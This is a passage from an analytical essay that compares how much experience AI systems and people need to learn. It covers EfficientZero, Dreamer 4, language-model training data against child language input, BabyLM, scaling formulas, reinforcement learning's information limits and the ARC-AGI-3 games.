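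Nobody has tried this, so the 60% is a guess. The memory limit explains why companies don't put such a network in a car, but not why no laboratory has demonstrated one. The writer admits that a few ideas are missing, particularly about how to learn a model of the world that carries over to new situations. Byrnes is therefore right about what current algorithms have achieved, but the example is weak evidence of how hard the missing ideas will be to find.

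### What evolution could have passed on

The last row of the driving table shows why counting evolution as hours of human experience doesn't work. It makes Tesla's system look about 11,000 times more efficient than people, and Waymo's about 550,000 times. Our ancestors' relatives also contributed to natural selection, since many of them died without descendants, and counting their hours would make both systems look even more efficient. Consistency would also require adding evolution to the systems' side, because the engineers who designed them had the same ancestors.

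In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel objects to treating evolution as training because of the genome's size. He says the genome is 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins. The weights of the largest language models (the numbers that training adjusts) take up terabytes. He concludes that the genome has no room for trained weights, and that most of what corresponds to training must happen during a person's life.

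The genome's capacity is even smaller than Patel's figure. DNA has four different letters, so each of the genome's 3 billion letters can hold two bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion connections. That is about one bit for every 17,000 connections, so evolution cannot have set their strengths individually.

But a short genome can still determine how the brain is laid out, which events feel rewarding, and how connections change with experience. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes this point and adds that the code to train a human-level AI might fit in a few hundred lines. The experiments with the small platform game offer two modest examples, the curiosity reward and the convolutional design, which both take very little code to describe. The agent with the curiosity reward finished in about 4 million steps,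 while a standard learning method without it was nowhere near finishing after 10 million. The convolutional design seems to have cut the agent's practice on the ordinary version by almost half.

Patel accepts much of this. He thinks evolution probably found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which specify what the brain learns to improve at. Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast, argued that the loss functions were the more important discovery. According to the essay, Byrnes doubts that innate rewards explain much of the gap and thinks the main reason is that the brain has a better learning algorithm.

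The remaining disagreement is partly about what the ratio is for. If evolution gave people a better way of learning, they do need less experience, and Patel would say this is the gap he is describing. The essay treats that way of learning as a head start that developers could match only by designing or searching for something equivalent, which would probably take a lot of computation. Both descriptions are compatible with the same ratio.

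The genome's size is a good reason not to add 4.4 trillion hours to the human side, because all those lives passed on at most 6 billion bits. Those bits may still be very useful. EMPA's built-in rule language, for example, was valuable because it ruled out most possible games in advance. Nobody has measured how much experience the genome saves a person in a similar way.

Infants provide a little evidence that evolution supplies the notion of objects. Dubey and colleagues cite research showing that babies have a basic form of this notion by two months, and removing this knowledge hurt adult players most. Recognising objects by category comes later, and hiding that information did less harm. But a two-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours looking at things, so rapid learning could also explain the early start.

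### Learning one more skill

Patel's second argument would hold even if general training on trillions of words only made up for what evolution gives people. Educated people can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, he argues, but language models that have finished their general training still need large amounts of specially made data for each further skill. He points to companies that hire hundreds of experts or more per skill to write examples and marking schemes for tasks as narrow as turning old files into polished Word documents. He compares this to a person needing a couple of decades of courses and millions of practice tasks to learn to format a document.

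This is a fairer comparison than most, because both learners have a broad education before the count begins. But his figures describe how much data AI companies buy, which may be far more than their models need. If the model will do a task for millions of customers, even a small improvement in reliability may justify another thousand examples. To measure the ratio, someone would have to train the model on different amounts of data and find how much it needs to match a person who has just learned the skill.

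Language models can also learn some new skills from very little data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes models that can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its instructions once. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to its input without any change to its weights. Patel's argument therefore applies mainly to skills that a model can't learn this way, probably including expert work in which much of the skill never appears in written instructions.

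Patel also uses robots as an example. A person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to teach AI systems complex, open-ended tasks. If the person needs ten hours and the AI has had one million, the ratio is at least 100,000, and it could be much higher because the AI has not yet learned the tasks. But this example has the same weakness as the driving lessons, because the person has used two arms since birth and a robot's control system may have had no comparable experience.

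### How a program practises in its own model

The other question is how to count practice that takes place outside the real task. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five learned from games played in the actual StarCraft and Dota 2 programs. A system that uses model-based reinforcement learning instead learns from real play how the game works, then continues practising inside the model it has learned.

EfficientZero is a clear example. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, built it on MuZero, an earlier program of the same type. It learns as follows:

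1. The program plays the real game and stores the images, its actions and the rewards.
2. One network turns each image into a list of numbers that describes the current situation. Another takes that description and a possible action, and predicts the next description and the reward.
3. Before each real action, the program tries out sequences of actions in this model. It spends most of its effort on the promising ones and then takes the action that led to the best predicted results.
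4. After the action, training adjusts the model to bring its predictions closer to what actually happened.
5. Training also adjusts the program's first guess about what to do, so that it moves closer to the choice that the search recommended. The next search then starts from a better guess.
6. The program goes back to old moments in its stored play and searches them again with the improved model, which gives it new lessons without new play.

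The fourth step lets the system learn much more from each moment of real play. MuZero trained its model only to predict rewards, the value of a situation and the choice of action. EfficientZero also trains its model to predict the description of the next situation, which contains at least several hundred numbers. It can therefore learn from every action, even when no reward arrives for minutes.

A model's small errors add up as it predicts further ahead. Ye and colleagues reduced one source of error by having the program predict the total reward over several steps rather than the reward at each step. In the tennis game Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a motionless player will miss the ball but hard to say exactly when the player will lose the point. The total reward depends much less on that exact moment.

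### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k test allows a program 100,000 decisions in each of 26 Atari games, which is about 1.85 hours of play. Researchers convert the scores to a scale on which random play is 0 and the human tester, who had about two hours of practice, is 1. The scaled score is

(program's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

On this test, EfficientZero had a mean of 1.94 and a median of 1.09, compared with 0.56 and 0.23 for MuZero. Ye and colleagues note that DQN, an early deep-learning program for Atari, reached similar averages only after 500 times as much play.

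*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the mean to 2.43 and the median to 1.29. The new version relies more on searching old moments again, because the results of its early play came from decisions it would no longer make. It beat the tester on 15 of the 26 games, so the AI-to-human ratio for real play is below 1 on most of the games.

The mean makes the program look better than it usually is. It scored 13.8 on Breakout and 12.4 on Demon Attack, and these two games contribute about two-fifths of the total. Without them, the mean would be about 1.5. On some other games, the program learned almost nothing. It scored about 100 on Private Eye, compared with the tester's 69,571; 1,974 on Seaquest, compared with 42,055; and 0 on Freeway, compared with 29.6.

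*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* observes that the games on which people still beat every program in the comparison mostly have rare rewards, have large areas to explore or require patience. A program learns its model from what it has seen, so the model can't predict a reward that the program has never found. A person who looks at Private Eye or Freeway can guess the goal. Dubey and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of knowledge helps a lot. In games like these, knowing where to look may help a program more than extra imagined practice.

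A program can also do well on this test without imagined practice. BBF doesn't search in a learned model, but it has a larger network and trains on its stored play more often. According to Wang and colleagues, it reached a mean of 2.25 and a median of 0.92. All of these programs use more computation to make up for having little play.

### Minecraft from recordings

EfficientZero still has to play the real game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. Its only experience was 2,541 hours of video of paid players, recorded with every key press and mouse movement. Finding a diamond takes about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, in a series of steps from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe.

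The training had three phases. First, a network learned to predict the next video frames from the earlier frames and the player's actions. This gave the agent a model that could simulate Minecraft. Second, the agent learned to imitate what the players did when they completed one of 20 tasks, such as mining iron, and to predict whether a task had been completed.

In the last phase, the agent practised inside the model by reinforcement learning. Each practice session started from a moment in the recordings, and the model generated the results of the actions the agent chose. The training also penalised the agent for moving too far from the behaviour it had imitated, partly to keep its actions reasonable.

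Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent for an hour in each of 1,000 new worlds. It found diamonds in 0.7% of them, or about seven, and made an iron pickaxe in 29%. Before the imagined practice, the same agent had made the pickaxe in 17% and had never found a diamond. An agent that only imitated the players, without first learning to predict the video, made the pickaxe in 0.6%. Most of the improvement on the pickaxe therefore came from learning the model, and the practice inside it added a smaller but clear gain.

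An earlier OpenAI agent learned by imitation from 270,000 hours of online video, about 100 times as much as the 2,541 hours used here, and never made even a wooden pickaxe in the same test. That is a large improvement between AI systems, but it doesn't give an AI-to-human ratio. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond, but they already know the game, so dividing 2,541 hours by 20 minutes would compare learning time with playing time. The 2,541 hours should be compared with the hours a newcomer needs to reach a success rate of 0.7%, which are probably few.

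Dreamer 4 also didn't show that recordings can teach the game with less total experience than live play. An earlier agent in the same series learned to find diamonds from scratch, with no human examples. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every trained copy did so within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours at the game's 20 updates a second. But this agent's task was easier in some ways, because it received a list of its possessions and could craft items with a single command, while Dreamer 4 had to read the screen and use the mouse.

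The advantage of Dreamer 4's method is that nobody has to run a half-trained agent on the real task. That matters little in Minecraft but a great deal for a robot that could break things or hurt someone.

The model also has faults, so the agent could learn the wrong things from it. It remembers only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. When a person tried 16 tasks inside the model, 14 worked as they would in the real game.

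### Whether imagined games belong in the count

Byrnes objects to leaving imagined games out of comparisons with people. He imagines a case in which AlphaZero needed only 100 of its 40 million games to learn the rules and played the rest in a model in its own memory. He would find that interesting, but he would still regard the full 40 million games as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

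His example shows how much the ratio depends on a technical detail. A keen player might play 73,000 games in twenty years. Counting 40 million games for the program gives a ratio of about 550, while counting 100 gives 0.0014. These differ by 5.6 orders of magnitude, although the program would play the same 40 million games and reach the same skill in both cases. If its model of the rules were perfect, nobody could tell the imagined games from the real ones by their moves.

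One reply is that people rehearse too, and not only when they play chess. The brain replays recent experiences during rest and sleep. Some of this replay may happen without people noticing, and perhaps much faster than in real time. If so, the human figures also leave out a lot of practice.

Byrnes doubts that unnoticed rehearsal happens on that scale. He also points out that a person replaying a memory or imagining a game pays little attention to anything else. Rehearsal therefore takes up time that people could spend on new experience, while a computer can run thousands of imagined games between two moments of a real one.

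A different reply is that real experience is the scarce kind. Ye and colleagues mention robots and health care, where each trial takes time or puts something at risk. A hospital that wants to limit the number of real patients a system learns from has no reason to care how many imagined patients the system has treated. Byrnes accepts this, and thinks imagined practice is important for solving problems with little data and plenty of computing power, but somewhat irrelevant to finding out how people and AI systems differ.

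If experience has to come from the task itself, imagined practice doesn't count. It is a form of computation, because it only helps the learner work out the consequences of what it has already seen. Byrnes's objection is still a good reason to report the amount of imagined practice separately. Otherwise, a program that does an enormous amount of it can look as if it learned like a person.

EfficientZero V2's published settings allow a rough estimate of that amount. For each real decision in an Atari game, the software trains on 256 stored moments and searches from each of them by imagining 16 steps. A step lasts four frames, or a fifteenth of a second of play. Then:

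100,000 decisions × 256 moments × 16 steps ≈ 410 million imagined steps

410 million / 15 ≈ 27 million seconds ≈ 7,600 hours

The total could be several times higher, because the program also trains on the five steps that follow each stored moment and may search from those too. But these searches are short branches from a limited number of real situations, and they repeat one another far more than 7,600 hours of real play would.

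The next table applies different counting rules to a typical game on which the program did at least as well as the tester. It assumes that the tester was 20 years old and had been awake 16 hours a day. One row also assumes that she imagined an hour of play for every hour she actually played.

| Experience counted | Program (hours) | Person (hours) | AI-to-human ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
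| Real play only | 1.85 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.0 |
| Real play, and imagined play by the program | 7,600 | 2 | 3,800 | 3.6 |
| Real and imagined play by both | 7,600 | 4 | 1,900 | 3.3 |
| Real play, and the person's earlier life | 1.85 | 117,000 | 0.00002 | −4.8 |
| Real and imagined play, and the person's earlier life | 7,600 | 117,000 | 0.06 | −1.2 |

The same result can therefore support a claim that the program is thousands of times less efficient than a person or tens of thousands of times more efficient. The first row is the right one for estimating how much real play a new game will require, but none of the rows is satisfactory for comparing learning methods. The program started with nothing, while the person had already lived 20 years, and adding those years to her total counts every hour of them as Atari practice.

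A better comparison would give both learners similar starting knowledge and count only their new experience, with imagined practice listed alongside. Programs that start from random weights can't be compared this way, but a language model that has already read about thousands of games can come much closer to a person's starting knowledge.

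## The data language models need beside what a person hears and reads

A language model gets most of its starting knowledge from pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. The model predicts the next token of a text, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token more probable. This process repeats for trillions of tokens.

### Words against words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to:

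2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words by the age of 18

Patel rounds this to 200 million. He puts the training data of the leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference close to a millionfold. The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens, 500,000 at 100 trillion and a million at 200 trillion, so "a million" is near the upper end of his range.

Some developers have published the size of their training data. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 were each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Those totals are 75,000 to 200,000 times the number of words a person hears and reads, or 4.9 to 5.3 orders of magnitude more. A token is on average a little shorter than an English word, but correcting for this would barely change the result.

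The human figure is also uncertain. Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) recorded children up to age four and found they heard a few million adult words a year, while Patel's rate gives almost 12 million. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on as few words as a child hears, use a round figure of 100 million words by age 13. Using the lower counts would raise the ratio by a factor of two or three.

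A larger problem is that the model and the person reach different levels. A leading model can answer questions about medicine, law and programming in dozens of languages. No person has that breadth, so the AI-to-human ratio at that level is zero. If the target is an ordinary adult's command of one language, the ratio should count only the text a model needs to reach it, which is presumably a small part of its training data.

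Developers also use more text than they have to, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one, and text from the internet has been plentiful. Patel's figures therefore compare the amount of text models were trained on with the amount of language people have heard and read. A model could need much less than that to match a person at a particular skill.

### Adding the senses

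Children also see, touch and move, and many people think this experience should count. Patel estimates that, with it included, a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If a person has had 10 to 100 billion tokens and a model 10 to 100 trillion, the model has had 100 to 10,000 times as many.

Other estimates put the child's total above the model's. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the child's 2 million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second. That comes to 1.15 petabytes, about 57 times as much as 10 trillion tokens of text stored at two bytes each.

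LeCun's rate per fibre was probably too high. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, or 10 bits per fibre. The two eyes see mostly the same things, so the second eye might add only a fifth. At 12 million bits a second, a 12-year-old who has been awake for 200 million seconds has received 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A large training set of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, at roughly four bits a token. The child has therefore received about 15 times as much information through the eyes as the training set contains.

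| Experience counted | Person | Model | AI-to-human ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, smallest model total | 200 million words | 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 | 4.7 |
| Language, largest model total | 200 million words | 300 trillion tokens | 1.5 million | 6.2 |
| Language and senses, in tokens | 10–100 billion tokens | 10–100 trillion tokens | 100–10,000 | 2–4 |
| Bits from the eyes to age 12 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | 0.07 | −1.2 |

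The last two rows differ mainly in how they treat repetition. Patel's total is 26 to 260 tokens per waking second. At four bits per token, the retina's 12 million bits a second would be 3 million tokens, at least 10,000 times as many. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 720 million bits and learns almost nothing. The retina removes some repetition, but it still sends a full view of the same kitchen every morning. Writers leave out much of what their readers already know, so a learner probably gains far more from one bit of text than from one bit from the eye. The row in bits is best read as an upper limit on how much a child could have learned by looking.

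Patel argues that the billions of sensory tokens cannot be what makes people intelligent, because people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. He adds that deaf people who communicate only through signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. He cites no studies for either claim, and the second may be wrong for a child in a signing family, who could see about as much conversation as a hearing child hears.

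The argument about blindness is more convincing because vision supplies so much of the data. Byrnes puts its share at more than 99%. If so, a blind 12-year-old has received about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, about a seventh of the amount in the model's text. But by some estimates, hearing, touch and the sense of movement together carry about as much data as vision, in which case the blind child would still have received more than the model.

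In either case, people can evidently learn to reason and talk without most of the visual data. Sensory experience may still be necessary, since a blind child still handles objects, moves around and finds out what happens when she drops things. One sense may also be able to replace another, so losing one may do less harm than its usual contribution suggests.

### Learning to recognise objects from video

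Emin Orhan tested whether networks can learn to see from the kind of visual experience people have. In 2021, he collected 1,301 hours of video, mostly from cameras worn on the head by children and adults, with some feature films. He trained networks without labels on all of the video and on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of it. He tested them on ImageNet, which has photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, after showing each network 13 labelled photographs of each kind, as two people had seen in an earlier study. Orhan set the human level at 90%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses.

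The best networks reached about 43%. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, extended the trend in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He estimated that one learning method would need 900,000 years of video and that a different method would need 1.4 billion years.

These figures are so large partly because the extrapolation is so sensitive to how fast accuracy improves. If accuracy rises by s points with every tenfold increase in data and g points are missing, the learner needs 10^(g/s) times as much data. Both methods were about 47 points short. The first improved by about 7 points per tenfold increase and the second by about 4.6, and this small difference accounts for the 1,500-fold difference between the estimates.

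Small changes in the test had a similar effect. The first estimate fell from 900,000 years to 6,400 when Orhan gave the networks about 26 labelled photographs of each object instead of 13, and to 3.9 years when he used all of ImageNet's labels to train a simple classifier on top of the network. The test with all the labels isn't comparable with the human one, but the test with 26 photographs may be fairer than the one with 13, because people had seen many of these objects before.

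*Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (Orhan, 2023) reached a very different conclusion. The earlier study had increased only the amount of video and kept the networks and images small. This time Orhan had 4,971 hours of video and trained 78 networks of different sizes, with images of up to 476 × 476 pixels. He fitted a formula in which accuracy is a product of three terms, one each for the logarithm of video length, network size and number of pixels.

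| Network | Video (years) | Network size (parameters) | Accuracy, 13 labels per object | Accuracy, about 26 labels per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest one trained | 0.6 | 0.6 billion | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Projection, all three doubled | 1.2 | 1.3 billion | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| Projection, all three quadrupled | 2.3 | 2.5 billion | 83.5% | 93.6% |

At 2.3 years of continuous video, the projection passes 90% only with the extra labels. The score on the stricter test rises about 12 points with each doubling of the video, so one more doubling, to about four and a half years, would probably bring it past 90% too. Both amounts are less than the ten years Orhan uses as a reference for the development of human vision. When he increased only the video for his smallest network, he again estimated 1 to 100 million years.

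The million-year gap therefore came mostly from studying small networks with small images. But the new estimate is also an extrapolation, because Orhan did not train the larger networks. On a harder test with distorted images, people score 72.3%. Increasing everything 25-fold, to 14.2 years of video, would bring the networks' accuracy to 70.6% with extra labels and only 45% without them.

### Models trained on a child's share of words

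The BabyLM competition allows a more direct comparison for language. Contestants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The organisers' standard set of 100 million words includes 29 million from conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified version of Wikipedia. Since 2025, a model may go through its text at most ten times.

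The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys to the house are lost" and "The keys to the house is lost". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score about 90%, and the combined judgement of 20 people scores 96%.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best models from three years of the contest and related research. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, scored highest, with 81% after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Children have nearly adult grammar by the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words. Five-year-olds presumably score above 86% on this test after half as many words as GPT-BERT, so the AI-to-human ratio at that level is at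 least 2.

That is a far smaller gap than 50,000. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some of the contest's models do about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that winners of the first contest, in 2023, beat Llama 2 in the contest's evaluation. Most of the text in a large training set seems to do little to improve a model's basic grammar.

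The small models do much worse at less common constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling is tall" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front to get "Is the boy who is smiling tall?" A learner who followed the simpler rule of moving the first "is" would say "Is the boy who smiling is tall?" Children rarely hear sentences that would rule this out, yet they learn the right rule. According to Bazin and colleagues, models trained on fewer than 100 million words hardly did better than guessing on such questions, and increasing the training data from 10 to 50 million words did not help. Some linguists think that children are born with knowledge of grammar that prevents this mistake. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the models' results neither confirm nor refute this.

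The models also lack other abilities that children have:

- They score below people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, even after special training for each task.
- On EWoK, which tests basic knowledge of the world, they score only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.
- They are much worse than children at recognising when a reply is uninformative, irrelevant or otherwise breaks the usual rules of conversation.
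- They do not reliably learn from examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the part of a network responsible for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 12 to 25 times as many words as Patel's 18-year-old has heard and read.

Some scores on the contest's tests mean little. In one test, the model reads about objects being moved between boxes and must pick a box's contents from five options. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that untrained models of a common type score about 42%, when guessing should give 20%. This happens because the scoring method favours answers of certain lengths and with common words. The same bias may also explain why Charpentier and colleagues saw scores start high, fall and rise again during training.

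Even the BLiMP result has two caveats. GPT-BERT's text was one-third standard contest material, one-third educational web pages and one-third Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-like articles written by a much larger language model. That larger model had learned from an enormous amount of text, so GPT-BERT benefited from experience not counted in its 100 million words. The contest also did not limit how many times a model could go through its text until a year later. Rereading counts as computation rather than new experience, but a child hears most sentences only once.

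Making the training more like a child's has helped surprisingly little. Small models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did as well on BLiMP as those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Presenting simple sentences before difficult ones, as parents tend to do, has not consistently improved results. No entry that learned from both text and images beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and the only such entry in 2025 scored 26.7 on the visual tests, compared with 49.7 for the organisers' best model.

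These results are weak evidence against the idea that the senses account for most of the difference between children and language models, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for years of handling things. Charpentier and colleagues also think the way the contest supplied its images made them harder to use.

Recent progress has been slow. In the 100-million-word category, the 2025 winner on language tasks averaged 58.4, while versions of the previous winner, GPT-BERT, that the organisers trained reached 63.0. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score posted in that category of the 2026 contest by early May was 80.75%.

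### How far a larger model could close the gap

Patel guesses that the leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, far fewer than the brain's 100 trillion connections. Larger models need less data to reach the same level, so perhaps size explains the gap. The usual way to estimate this is a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, in their work on a model called Chinchilla:

L = L₀ + A/N^a + B/D^b

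L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to give it about 1% less data. At the best division between the two, these small changes cancel out:

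a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is then b/a times the data term, and the total loss above L₀ is (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. If the model becomes infinitely large, its size term disappears. It can then reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28, which gives about an 8.5-fold saving. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found errors in that estimate and corrected the values to about 0.35 and 0.37, which gives about a 7-fold saving. Patel rounds the result to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different curve, because even an infinitely large model would save less than a factor of 10. An 8.5-fold saving would reduce a ratio of 50,000 to about 6,000, and a ratio of a million to about 120,000.

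Most of the possible reduction in data would come from the first increases in model size. A model with 20 times as many parameters, which would match the number of connections in the brain, would need about a quarter of the data. Nobody knows whether a connection in the brain does as much as a parameter.

The formula gives a larger reduction for models that are too small for their amount of data. If a model was trained on ten times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, infinite size would cut the data needed by a factor of about 30. This applies to many small commercial models, but probably not to the largest ones. Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter, and Patel's guesses for the leading models imply between 2 and 60.

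All of this assumes the fitted curve holds far outside the range of the data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with up to about 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and the calculation extends their curve to infinite size. The formula also treats the effects of size and data as separate, so a larger model gains no more from an additional token than a small one. If that is wrong for very large models, the saving could be much greater. The fit describes one kind of network and one way of training it, so it does not limit what a better learning method could achieve.

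The target level matters here too, because the calculation keeps the loss at the level of a leading model, and people are worse at predicting the next token than even the models of 2022. The formula can also be applied to a person's 200 million words. An infinitely large model trained on only those words would predict text about as well as a compute-optimal model trained on 1.7 billion tokens. That is thousands of times less text than current models are trained on, and such a model would fall far short of an adult's abilities. Patel's conclusion therefore seems right for current training methods, if the curve can be trusted.

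### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to need less text is to train on it more than once. Training on the same text up to four times lowers the loss almost as much as training on the same total amount of text without repeats. Companies have usually preferred new text because it was available and slightly better.

Changing the learning method can reduce the data needed even more. GPT-2, an older design that only predicts the next word, scored 75% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words. GPT-BERT, which also learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, scored 81% after 10 million. It therefore needed less than a tenth of the data to match GPT-2 on this test, although part of the improvement came from better training text and more passes over it.

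Yang and colleagues (2025) developed a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. It has three steps:

1. Software searches the training text for pairs of documents on similar subjects.
2. A language model learns to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. This model then writes new documents based on the whole collection, and the developers add them to the training text.

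Ordinary pre-training handles each document separately. The new method also uses the connections between documents, because to write a related document the model has to infer what the first one is about. In tests on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, the method beat simple repetition. It achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from having 20 times as much original text. If that improvement grows with the logarithm of the amount of text, the best result is equivalent to having about six times as much text. The search for similar documents used another trained model, so the gain does not come entirely from the fixed text.

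Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on neural cellular automata before training it on text. These automata are grids of cells that change according to randomly chosen rules, and the model had to work out the rule from a grid's earlier states to predict the next one. After about 160 million tokens of this, it learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast and ended with up to 6% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text instead helped less. The grids contain no words or facts, so the model must have learned something more general from them, probably how to find a rule in its input and apply it.

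Suppose that an infinitely large model cut the data needed by a factor of 8.5, four passes over the data cut it by a factor of 4, and synthetic documents cut it by a factor of 6. Together they would cut it by a factor of about 200, reducing a ratio of 50,000 to 250 and a ratio of a million to 5,000. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the savings overlap and very large models tend to memorise repeated text.

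### One bit per attempt

After pre-training, companies train their models further by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a model can learn very little from each hour of this training. He compares how much information pre-training and reinforcement learning provide for the same amount of computation.

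In pre-training, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token, which is roughly what it takes to pick one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000. Once the model has learned how common each token is, that maximum falls to about 11 bits. Late in training, the model can predict most of the text, and about 3 bits per token remain. As a rough check, Ord estimates that GPT-4 learned from about 10¹³ tokens and has about 10¹² parameters, which can hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, or again about 3 bits per token.

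In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability q, the result provides

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

The result of each attempt provides at most one bit of information, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 99% it provides 0.08 bits, so making a nearly reliable model fully reliable takes many attempts. When Ord wrote, the chains of reasoning in such training were often more than 10,000 tokens long, which works out to less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses that a model writes about a million tokens, or less than 0.000001 bits per token. He puts the overall reduction compared with pre-training at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

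Ten million attempts would provide at most 10 million bits. Late in pre-training, a model gets that many bits from about 3.3 million tokens, or roughly thirty books.

Ord cautions that these figures are the most a model could learn, and that it may learn less from either kind of training. Developers can raise the maximum by giving partial credit for unfinished tasks, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a detailed score. Some bits are also more useful than others, since whether a program works is always relevant to writing programs, while the exact wording of a careless internet comment is almost never useful.

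The limit also depends on what the training method uses. A person who spends a month on a failed project gets one bit from the final result too, but she also learns from every error message and conversation along the way. An AI system sees error messages, but training that rewards only the final result does not directly teach it to predict them. Language models might do better on long tasks if they were trained to predict the result of each action, as EfficientZero was.

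Reinforcement learning has nevertheless made models much better at mathematics and programming. Ord hypothesizes that it can teach a narrow skill very well, but that broad knowledge requires the much larger amount of information in pre-training. If so, further reinforcement learning should improve the skills that companies train for and produce fewer unexpected abilities in other areas. A good test of this would need tasks for which no company has prepared its models.

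## How present models learn an unfamiliar game

When a game's makers have kept it secret, neither a language model nor a person has played it before, though both bring a lot of starting knowledge to it. If only the actions taken in the new game count as experience, the AI-to-human ratio compares how well the two use their starting knowledge and leaves out the experience they needed to acquire it.

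A language model usually learns an unfamiliar game in context. Each new screen is added to the text the model reads before its next action, so the model can notice that pressing a key moved a square to the left, guess a rule and test it. The number of actions it needs to learn the game therefore measures how efficiently it learns in context.

### The games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-documented test of this ability. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Anyone can play 25 of its 135 games. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models and produce official scores, and it reserves the other 55 for a competition.

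The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn they press one of up to five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell, and the game shows the result. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels, which get harder because the player must combine what they learned in earlier ones. The public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), which tests a program that learns such games by writing code.

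Players know which actions are available, but not what the actions do, what the objects are or what counts as winning. A model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win. Human testers received the same information, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go", so players can't use some of the knowledge that made people fast in Dubey and colleagues' platform game. They still assumed that players understand objects, simple geometry, gravity and bouncing, and know that some things on the screen may pursue goals.

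### Where the human baseline comes from

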